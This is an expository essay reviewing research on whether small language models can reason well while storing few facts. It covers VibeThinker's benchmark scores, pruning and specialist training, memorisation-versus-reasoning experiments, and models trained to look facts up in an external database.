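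The hypothesis relies heavily on GPQA as the test of knowledge, but GPQA also tests reasoning. A chemistry question might require the model to know how a reagent behaves and then follow a molecule through four reactions, so a wrong answer could come from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning.

One result suggests that missing knowledge is a large part of the problem. Xu and colleagues also tested the model with a method that uses much more computation. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, extracts five important claims from each, and judges whether each claim is true. Each solution's vote is the share of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power, so a solution with four passing claims gets only about a third of a vote. This removed about half of the model's remaining errors on AIME but only 9 per cent of those on GPQA. More computation can help the model correct an algebra mistake,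 but it can't supply a fact that the model never stored. The pattern isn't entirely consistent, since the method removed only 18 per cent of the errors on a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Other results suggest that GPQA is a poor measure of how much a model knows. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B, yet it scores 6 points higher on GPQA and 10 points lower on AIME. It also scores slightly higher on GPQA than the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 75.0. A 4-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to have stored more science than a model 26 times its size, so much of the difference must come from training. By October 2026, Google's Gemma4-31B had reached 91.3, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro, according to a table of developer results summarised in Le Fil IA's *Nanbeige publie Nanbeige4.3-33B, un modèle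 ouvert de 33 milliards de paramètres* (2026). Li's finding that GPQA scores climb steadily at a fixed model size, while recall of facts does not, supports the same conclusion.

VibeThinker's low GPQA score therefore probably reflects both the model's limited capacity and the choice of what to train it on. The table supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, that two models of about the same size can differ considerably in their balance of mathematical skill and scientific competence. It doesn't establish that 3 billion parameters are enough for first-rate reasoning, or that they are too few for a much better GPQA score.

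A search tool would supply isolated facts that VibeThinker lacks, such as a boiling point, but would not make up for missing concepts and procedures. Missing concepts and procedures are probably the larger problem, because GPQA's questions were chosen to be hard for people outside the field to answer with a web search.

Xu and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would give VibeThinker the relevant facts along with each question and measure how much its score rose. VibeThinker-3B might supply the reasoning part of a cognitive core, but it can't easily look up what it doesn't know, because Weibo did not train it to call tools. In notes copied in TerraBytes' *VibeThinker 3B*, the developers advise against using it for function calls or as an autonomous coding agent, and recommend larger models for general-knowledge questions.

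### Outside the contest hall

Contest problems make small reasoning models look more capable than they are. Each problem statement contains almost all the information needed, there is one right answer, and the same types of problem recur year after year. Developers can also generate any number of similar problems for training and grade the answers automatically. Most other work lacks these features. For example, a programmer fixing a fault in a large system must first find out which of its thousands of files matter, and may never be certain that the repair is complete.

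There are few independent tests of VibeThinker-3B outside contests, and they are small. A user posted the most informative one on Hugging Face, on the page of the developers' account, WeiboAI. The model solved 54 of 80 small logic-grid puzzles of the "who owns the zebra?" kind at the first attempt. Many of the failures were answers that broke the strict layout rules, but even after repeated chances to correct the layout, its accuracy reached at most 85 per cent. Qwen3.5-4B, with its parameters rounded to 4 bits, did about as well. The developers asked whether rounding had harmed VibeThinker, but the user found that the full-precision version had no advantage over Qwen either.

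These puzzles require no outside facts, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the result. If VibeThinker had better general reasoning than Qwen, it should have won here, as it did on AIME. Eighty puzzles are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that some of VibeThinker's advantage is skill at the kinds of problem it practised.

Reports from programmers are mixed. In *It's a very strong model for what it is trained! Bravo!*, the user codingquark-personal found the model exceptionally good at hard programming problems of the type it was trained for. On the discussion site Hacker News, one commenter had some success using it to review source code for security. Another tried it on a set of known security bugs and it found none. That commenter suggested that finding bugs requires collecting information from all over a program, which is difficult without tools. These are anonymous accounts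 of informal trials, but they fit the rest of the evidence.

Similar models have been tested more broadly by independent evaluators. Nanbeige, the research team of the Chinese recruitment platform BOSS Zhipin, makes a reasoning model for agent tasks with 4.2 billion parameters. It scored 15 on a general index of capability, the highest of any open model with fewer than 20 billion parameters (Artificial Analysis, *Nanbeige4.3-3B is the highest scoring open weights model under 20B total parameters*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored 20, and a newer Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters scored 25. On the same evaluator's test of factual knowledge, the Nanbeige model answered 19 per cent of the questions correctly and Qwen3.8 27B 17 per cent. The small model was therefore level on facts and behind overall, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. But this is only one pair of models,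 and Li's comparison of 93 models, which indicates that knowledge grows with size, is much better evidence.

Nanbeige's larger model fits the hypothesis better, because it beats a model of about the same size on command-line tasks and physics problems but answers fewer factual questions correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026), this 33-billion-parameter model ties with Qwen3.8 27B overall. It completed 30 per cent of a set of command-line tasks, compared with Qwen's 6 per cent, and solved 16 per cent of a set of hard physics problems, compared with 4 per cent. It answered 12 per cent of the factual questions correctly, compared with Qwen's 17 per cent, but it declined to answer 71 per cent of them, so it may know more than its score suggests.

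Results on these newer tests also qualify Xu and colleagues' description of VibeThinker as "frontier-level". They compared it with the leading models of late 2025 and early 2026, and the large companies have released stronger ones since. AIME can no longer show the difference, because even the 33-billion-parameter Nanbeige model scores 95.2 on the 2026 paper. A small model may therefore match a large one on an exam only because the exam has become too easy to separate them. Harder tests can still show a difference. Gemma4-31B, which nearly equals Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA, scored zero on the latest version of the command-line test in the table that Le Fil IA summarised.

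### Reasoning learned from less text

VibeThinker-3B is a small model built with large resources. Alibaba had pretrained its base model on a very large amount of text and code, and strong teacher models wrote its practice solutions. Weibo put the cost of training the earlier VibeThinker-1.5B at $7,800, which excludes the cost of building the base model and the teachers.

*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) argues that VibeThinker-1.5B's reasoning skill came mainly from the training Weibo's researchers gave it. The base model scored 4.3 on the 2025 AIME and zero on a set of programming problems, and Weibo's training raised these scores to 74.4 and 55.9. Alibaba released the base model in September 2024, before the AIME problems existed, so it can't have memorised the answers. But a model can score almost nothing on hard problems and still have learned the language, algebra and programming concepts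 that later training depends on. VibeThinker shows that a finished reasoning model can be small, though it leaves open whether a model could learn to reason without broad training.

Microsoft's Phi models were the best-known earlier attempt to get more from less text. The first, in 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters and learned to program from carefully filtered code and from textbook-like lessons written by a larger OpenAI model. In its 2024 report on a later version, Phi-3-mini, Microsoft acknowledged that the model was too small to store many facts and suggested adding a search engine.

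In May 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further in *HRM-Text*, training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 40 billion different tokens, some of them repeated. The training took 46 hours and cost about $1,500. Alibaba had trained its 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 36 trillion tokens, 900 times as many. HRM-Text's training data consisted entirely of instructions paired with responses instead of ordinary web text, and the model learned to predict only the responses.

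The network is also unusual in that it runs its two groups of layers repeatedly on the same text. One group runs three times to make quick refinements, then the other runs once to keep track of the broader context, and the whole cycle happens twice. This uses about four times the computation of a single pass without adding any parameters, which makes sense if reasoning needs computation more than storage.

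HRM-Text's scores show a split between reasoning and knowledge like VibeThinker's. It scored 84.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 56.2 per cent on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 75.5 and 40.0 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, Olmo 3 did better, with 65.8 per cent to HRM-Text's 60.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that factual breadth depends more than reasoning does on model size and varied training data. They propose connecting a compact reasoning model to an outside store of facts, but they have not built such a system.

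Their own experiments complicate the split. They trained an ordinary network of the same size on the same data, with the same amount of computation, to predict both instructions and responses. It scored 40.6 on MMLU. Predicting only the responses raised the score to 47.7, letting the network read each instruction as a whole raised it to 53.2, and the new design raised it to 60.7. None of these changes added a source of facts, so MMLU, like GPQA, partly measures how well a model can use what it has stored.

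HRM-Text also had help from its training data, which included millions of passages rewritten from Wikipedia and mathematics solutions written by much larger models. A large Llama model generated one of the sources, OpenMathInstruct 2, from the practice problems of GSM8K and MATH, two of the tests on which HRM-Text scores above all its rivals. The researchers checked for copies of the test questions and found that these may have helped only on a reading test. But HRM-Text still trained on problems closely resembling those in the tests, an advantage that most of the models in the comparison did not have to the same degree.

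It also reached a modest level. VibeThinker-1.5B, which is only 50% larger but started from a broadly pretrained model, scored 95.0 on a 500-problem sample of MATH.

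## Does a specialist have to learn broadly first?

VibeThinker's broadly pretrained base model may have been essential to its reasoning, or just a convenient place to start. Goedecke gives a reason to think it was essential. People learn a way of reasoning from concrete examples, and can apply it elsewhere only after using it many times. If language models are similar, a model that lost the examples might lose the technique too. A chemist who learned to balance equations from the one for burning methane could forget everything about methane and still balance equations, but a language model might not be able to.

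Goedecke also worries that a model's size may limit how well it can reason. Researchers at Anthropic found that a question about dogs activates only a "dog" pattern of neurons in a small model, while a large model also has patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on abstractions like these, and representing them takes many parameters, a small model will reason badly however it learns.

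Only some of these worries would rule out a cognitive core. If a developer needs broad data only during training, the finished model can still be small and know little. But if the finished model has to keep that broad knowledge, or has to be large, a cognitive core isn't possible.

### Learning the parts before the whole

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked when a network can learn a narrow skill from examples of that skill alone. They used an artificial task built on parity. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each input has a few control bits, which select a subtask, followed by the task bits.

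Suppose there are two control bits, A and B, and six task bits, 1 0 1 1 1 0. When only A is on, the correct answer is the parity of the first, fourth and fifth task bits, which are 1, 1 and 1, so the answer is 1. When only B is on, it is the parity of the second, third and sixth, which are 0, 1 and 0, so the answer is also 1. When both are on, it is the parity of all six bits, and since four of them are 1, the answer is 0. A network that can already do A and B has a shortcut, because the parity of its two earlier answers, 1 and 1, is also 0. The network has to learn which bits belong to which subtask only from examples and their correct answers.

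The main experiment had four subtasks, each using four of 64 task bits, so the composite task used 16. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network can't approach the answer gradually either, because the parity of 15 of the 16 right bits matches the correct answer only half the time, no better than guessing.

Of 40 networks trained on equal shares of the four subtasks and the composite task, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it within 2 billion examples.

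Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network's first layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. Networks with only one hidden layer learned the task more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. But this division between layers can't be the whole explanation, because the shallower networks also learned faster when the data included the subtasks.

The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text. Parity is close to the worst case for learning a whole without its parts, because a nearly correct method gets no partial credit. Someone learning to translate, by contrast, gets some sentences right long before mastering the grammar. The extra data was also broad only in a modest sense, since it consisted entirely of the parts of the target task. The result is a good argument for teaching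 a specialist the prerequisites of its job, but not for teaching it unrelated subjects.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much of the prerequisites a model needs. They trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on computer-generated word problems. Each problem combined a chain of arithmetic operations with a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In pretraining, the models got problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used problems of every length in both settings.

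Reinforcement learning failed to carry the longer chains of reasoning over to the second setting if pretraining had included no problems from that setting, or only 0.1 per cent. With 1 per cent, the models improved greatly there, even on problems with 20 operations. This is probably because a model has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it. In a related experiment, reinforcement learning extended what the models could do only when it used problems slightly harder than those in pretraining.

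This suggests that a specialist's early training has to cover the basics of each subject it will work in, but can include very little material on each. The models were tiny and the settings differed in little more than vocabulary, so the 1 per cent figure may not hold for subjects that differ more, such as medicine and law.

### General text and specialised text

Experiments with real text show a weaker need for breadth. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) sorted a large collection of web pages into 16 clusters by topic. They first trained one model on the whole collection, then made 16 copies and trained each on a single cluster. Software then sent each test question to the most suitable specialist.

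At 1.3 billion parameters, specialists trained only on their own cluster did much worse than one general model of the same size. Sharing the first 40 billion tokens or so of training was enough to bring the specialists roughly level with the general model. With a total budget of 720 billion tokens, the estimated best point to split was after 340 billion, a little less than half. Specialists made this way scored 1.5 to 2 per cent higher than the general model on a set of common tests.

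The specialists did poorly without shared training partly because all 16 had to split 360 billion tokens, leaving each with only 22.5 billion. Shared training is done once for all 16. Seto and colleagues say that a developer interested in a single domain should train on that domain for as long as there is data. At 125 million parameters, the specialists did best with no general training. The researchers attribute this to how little text such small models need before further training stops helping much.

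Specialised training can also begin during general pretraining. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tested this by mixing a small share of text on chemistry, music or mathematical proofs into ordinary pretraining data and repeating it 10 to 50 times. After fine-tuning on the same text, these models did better in their subject than models trained on that text only during fine-tuning, and they forgot less of their general knowledge. They also needed up to 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens to reach a given level in the subject.

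*Nothing from Something* (2026) measures how much general text contributes to a very narrow skill. The researchers taught arithmetic to networks the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, using very few examples involving zero. A network pretrained on web text correctly solved more than 60 per cent of problems involving zero after seeing 64 such examples, and more than 90 per cent after 1,024. A network with no language training also learned, but more slowly. On average, language pretraining cut the number of examples needed by 48.5 per cent. That reduction is large when examples are scarce, but it matters little to a developer who can generate millions of arithmetic problems.

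### Why a small model loses rare tasks

Broad training also has drawbacks, most of all for small models. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues explain why a small model may fail to learn a task from a broad training mixture even though it could learn that task if trained on it alone.

They begin with simple networks that learn many tasks at once through a layer of limited width. We can think of the width as a number of slots, each of which holds one feature, meaning a pattern that helps with some task. A feature's strength is the amount of error it removes on its task. Huang and colleagues prove that the best possible network of a given width keeps the features with the highest values of

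priority = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose there are three tasks, each of which needs one feature, and the network has two slots. The strengths and shares here are invented.

| Task | Strength | Share of broad data | Priority in broad data | Share of narrow data | Priority in narrow data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation | 1 | 70% | 0.70 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Programming | 2 | 25% | 0.50 | 75% | 1.50 |
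| Organic chemistry | 4 | 5% | 0.20 | 15% | 0.60 |

With the broad data, the network keeps conversation and programming but loses chemistry, even though the chemistry feature removes the most error whenever a chemistry question comes up. A wider network with three slots would keep all three. The developer can also keep chemistry without enlarging the network, by cutting conversation to 10 per cent of the data and leaving the ratio of programming to chemistry unchanged. The two slots then go to programming and chemistry, and the network loses conversation.

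Complex tasks are affected in the same way as rare ones. If a task depends on 20 weak features instead of one strong one, each weak feature has a low priority, and a small network may keep only a few of them.

More training doesn't solve the problem. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with 32 tasks, training for ten times as long brought no further improvement. A small network learns something from each example of a rare task, but training on the common tasks then overwrites it, because the network still makes errors on those tasks and correcting them changes the same parameters. A large network has room to learn the common tasks almost completely. After that, they cause only small changes to its parameters, so what it has learned about the rare task lasts until the next example.

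The researchers tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, so the total number of examples stayed the same. Narrow networks improved after each batch but lost almost all of the gain before the next one. Wide networks kept part of the gain each time and built on it.

They then pretrained ordinary language models, with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of text that included an invented task: comparing secret numbers assigned to 100 random words. Each training example had three words, such as "address analyze pony", and the last word indicated whether the first had a lower number than the second. When such examples were rare, only the larger models learned to compare pairs that were not in the training data. In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text often changed the relevant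 neurons along the same direction as the task required, which interfered with the changes needed for the task. The 1-billion-parameter model had almost no such interference.

Huang and colleagues suggest that giving a task a larger share of the training data may be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model. This is encouraging for specialist models, but the researchers tested only a few invented tasks in language models, and none of the models was trained for as long as commercial small models usually are.

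The theory also assumes that the tasks have no features in common, whereas in the parity experiment the model built on the simple tasks to learn the hard one. If a developer cuts everyday language to make room for chemistry, the model will struggle with chemistry textbooks, which are written in everyday language. Removing material helps when that material competes with the specialist's job, but harms when the job builds on it. Neither experiment shows how to distinguish these cases in real text.

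Some of this evidence supports Goedecke. The larger models in these experiments retained particular examples long enough to learn the rule behind them, and Huang and colleagues argue that memorising can therefore help a model learn abstractions. Karpathy hopes that a model with less memory will have to learn general patterns, but during training, at least, too little memory may prevent it from doing so.

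### What reasoning draws on

If a model needs examples to learn a technique, which examples did it learn from, and does it still depend on remembering them?

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, back to their pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For each answer, the researchers estimated how much every document in a sample of 5 million had raised or lowered the probability of that answer. They used a mathematical approximation because measuring the effect exactly would mean retraining the model without each document in turn, which would take an impractical amount of computation.

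For 55 per cent of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30 per cent of those put to the larger one, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7 per cent and zero, although many of the intermediate answers appeared elsewhere in the sample.

The documents that influenced mathematical answers mostly showed how to do something. For slope questions, a document that explained or programmed the calculation was among the 100 most influential in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others, even when the numbers differed. Answers to factual questions mostly drew on separate documents. Computer code had an unusually strong influence on the mathematical answers and was over-represented among both the helpful and the harmful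 documents.

So Goedecke is probably right that models learn techniques from worked examples. The models in this study seem to have combined many demonstrations of a method into something they could apply to new numbers; they were not looking up the answers to old problems. The evidence is limited because Ruis and colleagues sampled only a small part of the pretraining data and may have missed rare documents that mattered more, although they think this unlikely. The overlap also held only between problems of the same type. Documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with arithmetic, which suggests that a model needs examples of each procedure to learn it.

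If procedures are what matter, developers might be able to teach some of them without any facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or mathematics. This first stage improved later training in several domains and with models of different sizes. But the models still needed to be trained on ordinary data in the experiment's second stage, so the results support using fact-free data to supplement broad training but don't show that it could replace that training.

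Whether a model still needs its memories after training is a separate question. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tested this by deliberately damaging a model's memory (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*). They worked mainly with OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

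Merullo and colleagues' method uses the curvature of the loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors. Curvature is high in a given direction if changing the weights slightly in that direction makes the errors rise steeply. They estimated it over about 20 million tokens of varied text. Parts of the weights used for many passages have high curvature, because changing them increases errors on almost all of the text. Parts used only to recite one particular passage have low average curvature, because changing them doesn't affect the rest of the text.

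The researchers broke the weights in three of the model's 32 layers into components, ranked these by curvature, and removed the flattest, keeping enough to preserve 60 per cent of the total curvature. They then compared the edited model's scores on a range of tests with those of the original.

| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
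| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

This looks much like what the cognitive core requires. The edited model could barely recite and had lost some facts, but it reasoned and read about as well as before. The facts it lost were mostly obscure. It remained almost as good at naming a country's largest city, while its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 per cent.

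Surprisingly, the edit impaired arithmetic, which most people would count as reasoning. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the original model had memorised its sums or calculated them with specialised machinery that other tasks rarely use. Either way, the loss hardly matters for a model that can use a calculator.

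The experiment is weaker evidence for a cognitive core than the table suggests, because the edited model still answered most of the factual questions the original could. It was also no smaller than the original, and had learned broadly before it was edited. The researchers warn that removed memories may return with further training. Even the scores above 100 per cent need some caution. In the researchers' example of improved logic, the edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true, then makes a second mistake that happens to cancel the first. They say their results could suggest training smaller models that specialise in reasoning, but leave that to future work.

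Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for the same division in unedited models. They gave multiple-choice questions to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from a model's internal activity before it began to answer. The classifier worked well on questions about science facts. On one set, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it was 69 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the most frequent answer. On logic and mathematics questions, it did little better than that baseline with two of the models, and 11 to 18 points better with Qwen2.5.

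A natural interpretation is that a model has often found a fact before it writes anything, but works out the answer to a reasoning problem as it writes. The researchers are more cautious because their classifier detects only simple patterns and might miss an answer that is present in another form. They had also noticed an earlier difference in the activity of the lower layers, but it depended on how the questions ended and shrank when they added the same final word to every question.

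They also compared 16 models on 24 tests. Within a model family, knowledge scores rose more steadily with size than reasoning scores did. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model scored much higher than the smallest on knowledge but only modestly higher on reasoning. This agrees with Li's results on factual recall and counts against Goedecke's worry that good reasoning needs many parameters. But models of different sizes also differ in their training, and some of the reasoning scores may not measure reasoning. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply for most models, which suggests that they had often just picked a plausible answer from the list. Having the models write out their reasoning reduced this problem for some of them but did not remove it.

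All of this evidence shows only associations. Finding out whether a specialist needs the rest of a general model requires removing the rest and checking whether the specialist still works.

### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

Michaud and colleagues compared three ways to make a small specialist: training it from scratch on the narrow task, distilling it from a large general model, and pruning a general model. To prune, they estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the narrow task and removed the parts that contributed least. They then trained the remaining network a little more on that task.

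In one experiment, researchers started with networks that recognise handwritten digits and tried to make specialists that recognise even digits with at least 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning produced smaller networks with less data than distillation or training from scratch did. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only the pruned networks reached the accuracy target reliably.

They then tried language models, with predicting Python code as the narrow task. They pruned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and compared the pruned models with new ones trained either on the code or on the predictions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. For a given size and accuracy, the pruned models needed much less additional training data. They call this finding tentative, partly because they did not tune the settings for each method.

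Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, found that pruned models usually did worse on tests of general ability than other models of their size. Pruning can still be the most efficient way to get a Python specialist, even if the result is a weak generalist for its size.

The comparison counts only the data used to make the specialist, which favours pruning, since a pruned Llama starts with what the original model learned when Meta, its developer, trained it. The specialist benefited from that broad training without keeping the whole network. Broad learning can therefore happen once, when the general model is trained, without every small model having to store that breadth in its weights.

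It is less clear what the pruned language models lost, because Michaud and colleagues tested them only on Python. The models may have kept a good deal of unrelated knowledge. After a little more training, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. Random removal should have done much worse if the network had kept its Python skills in one place and its knowledge of history in another. The skills are apparently spread across the whole network and mixed with everything else.

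The researchers could check this in the parity networks, where pruning for one composite task often left another partly recoverable. After an extra round of training with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero unless the chosen task needs them, they could prune further without harming that task, and could no longer recover the other one. Whether this training works as well in a language model matters to anyone who hopes to make models safer by making them narrow.

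How far this can go may depend on what general intelligence in these models consists of. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a general model might be a large collection of separate mechanisms for particular tasks, in which case a developer could in principle transfer only the few that a specialist needs. Alternatively, its ability might come from a single algorithm, and a specialist as strong as the general model would then need most of it. Ruis and colleagues' finding that slope problems and arithmetic draw on different documents fits the first possibility better, at least for simple mathematics. But random pruning works so well that even separate mechanisms may be hard to extract cleanly.

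The evidence so far suggests that a specialist needs breadth much more during training than afterward. Its training has to include the parts of its task and at least a little of every subject it will work in, and the cheapest way to get these is usually to start from a general model. The finished specialist can lose much of its ability to recite, and some of its rarer facts, with little effect on logic or reading. None of these experiments removed most of a model's facts and then tested its reasoning, so they are far from showing that Karpathy's core is possible.

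A specialist may need broad knowledge again if its job changes. The parity networks that had never been trained on the subtasks could not learn the composite task, and a model that has lost the basics of a neighbouring subject might have similar trouble learning new tasks in that subject. Its developer would probably do better to return to the general model and extract a new specialist from it.

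## Can facts be kept outside the weights?

Merullo and colleagues weakened a model's memory after it had learned its facts. A developer could instead try to keep most facts out of the weights from the start by training the model to look them up. Researchers at Cornell University built such a model in 2025. They first called it a "Large Memory Language Model", which fits the network together with its database, and later changed "Large" to "Limited", which fits the network alone.

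### Training a model to look things up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, distinguish common knowledge from specific knowledge. In the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769," the common knowledge is that people have birth dates, which a model can use in any biography. The date itself is useful in very few other sentences, so the researchers put it in a database.

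They begin by running a tagger over the training text. The tagger is a language model with 8 billion parameters, and it inserts a lookup before each specific fact. With the special markers replaced by words, the Napoleon sentence becomes:

`Napoleon was born on (look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.`

Software then copies the fact into the database as a record with three parts: an entity (Napoleon), a relation (birth date) and a value (August 15, 1769).

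Next, the researchers train a small network on the tagged text. It predicts each token from the ones before it, as in ordinary pretraining, but the training software ignores its errors on the value inside the lookup. The loss is

L = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens),

where the sum leaves out the looked-up values and the marker that closes each lookup. The network therefore gains nothing by memorising the date. It does gain by predicting the query "Napoleon, birth date", and by predicting the date when it appears again after the lookup, where it only has to copy.

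When someone uses the finished model, it writes "Napoleon was born on" and then a query. Software pauses the model, finds the record closest in meaning to the query, inserts the value and lets the model continue. To compare meanings, the software converts queries and records into lists of numbers, so "date of birth" can match "birth date". If no record is similar enough, the software inserts the word "unknown".

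The researchers trained the tagger on examples from GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model. GPT-4o could see each whole passage, so some of its queries relied on information from later in the text, which a model writing from left to right would not yet have. To filter these out, the researchers trained another model to predict the queries and discarded those it predicted least accurately. The tagger then processed about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and produced 54.6 million facts about 9.5 million entities. The small model stores few facts, but its developers needed much larger models to decide which facts it should leave out.

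### What the Cornell models gained and lost

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained ordinary models of the same sizes on the same text without lookups. They had both kinds write short biographies and scored them with FactScore, which measures the percentage of claims that a trusted source supports. With 382 million parameters, the ordinary model scored 14.0 and the lookup model scored 31.9. Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0.

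The models' biographies of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura show both the benefit and its limits. The ordinary 382-million-parameter model described him as an album by a Japanese singer. The lookup model correctly identified him as a footballer and retrieved his birth date. But when it looked up the year he joined a club, the database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, and the model made up the year 2013. A smaller lookup model retrieved the same club and wrote 2015. The database can return the wrong kind of value, and the model may then invent what is missing.

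Lookups helped less on T-REx, a test in which the model fills in a fact missing from a statement. The correct answer appeared among the model's first five words 58.1 per cent of the time, up from 52.0 for the ordinary model. The first token was correct 34.6 per cent of the time, almost unchanged from 34.5.

Ordinary retrieval did better on this test. An existing GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, given four Wikipedia passages for each question, scored 75.8 per cent on the five-word measure, while a lookup model of the same size scored 58.7. The lookup model scored higher on biographies, by 23.9 to 20.1. Whole passages contain more information than the database, and some may include the missing answer word for word, although small models often fail to use the text they retrieve. The two models had also trained on different data, so the comparison is rough.

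These tests are better evidence that the model can use a lookup than that it starts one when needed, because the researchers raised the probability of a lookup in the biography test and forced one at the missing word in T-REx.

When the database was disconnected, the 382-million-parameter model's FactScore fell to 12.8 and its T-REx score fell to 38.5, well below the ordinary model's 52.0. The model depends on the database for factual questions, as its designers intended. However, its T-REx score was still far from zero, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights.

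The cognitive core also requires the model to think as well as an ordinary one, and the evidence for this is weak. On five tests of common sense and language understanding, the lookup model averaged 37.8 per cent and the ordinary model 37.7 per cent. Random guessing would score 30.7 per cent. Both models scored so close to this that a loss of reasoning ability would have been hard to detect.

The clearest advantage of the database is that facts can be deleted from it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to look up the authors' details, then deleted the records for 5 per cent of them. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never trained on those authors, and the edited model performed no worse on everything else. The best competing method,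 which changes the weights to suppress the unwanted facts, did some damage to the model's other abilities.

Deletion worked this well partly because the researchers assumed that the database contained everything about the authors. In a large collection of real text, the tagger would miss some mentions of a person, and the network could learn from those. Deleting the person's record would then leave some information about them in the weights.

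### How many facts can a lookup replace?

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, worked out mathematically how much smaller a model can be if it looks facts up. They presented the work at a 2026 conference under the title *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*. Like the Cornell group, they treat a fact as a name, an attribute such as birthplace, and a value.

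Their limit on memorisation comes from counting. A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each can have at most 2^(bP) different settings. To be able to learn any possible set of facts, it needs at least one setting for each set. With *N* people, and *V*ₐ possible values for each attribute *a*, this requires

P ≥ (N / b) × Σₐ log₂ Vₐ.

Each person in their experiments has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, so storing these facts takes about 31 bits per person. A model that used all 16 bits of every parameter would need at least 2 million parameters to store these facts for a million people. At the more realistic 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it would need about 16 million. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of people.

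This limit assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that knowing a person's address doesn't help predict their occupation, and that the model must recall all of them perfectly. Real facts are more predictable. When Houliston and colleagues made members of the same family more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, smaller models could store the same number of facts.

With a lookup tool, the number of people no longer matters. Houliston and colleagues prove that a network with at most eight layers can answer questions about any number of people, by the following steps:

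1. It recognises the attribute from the wording of the question. "Where was … born?" means birthplace.
2. It writes the start of the query for that attribute.
3. It copies the name from the question into the query.
4. It copies the value that the database returns into the answer.

None of these steps requires the network to store any facts about the person in its weights. The same network also works with any database of this form, whereas a memorising model needs new weights for each new set of facts.

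The proof makes strong assumptions. The database always returns the right value, every question follows a fixed template, and the opening words of the question identify the attribute. Names and answers can't exceed a set length. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

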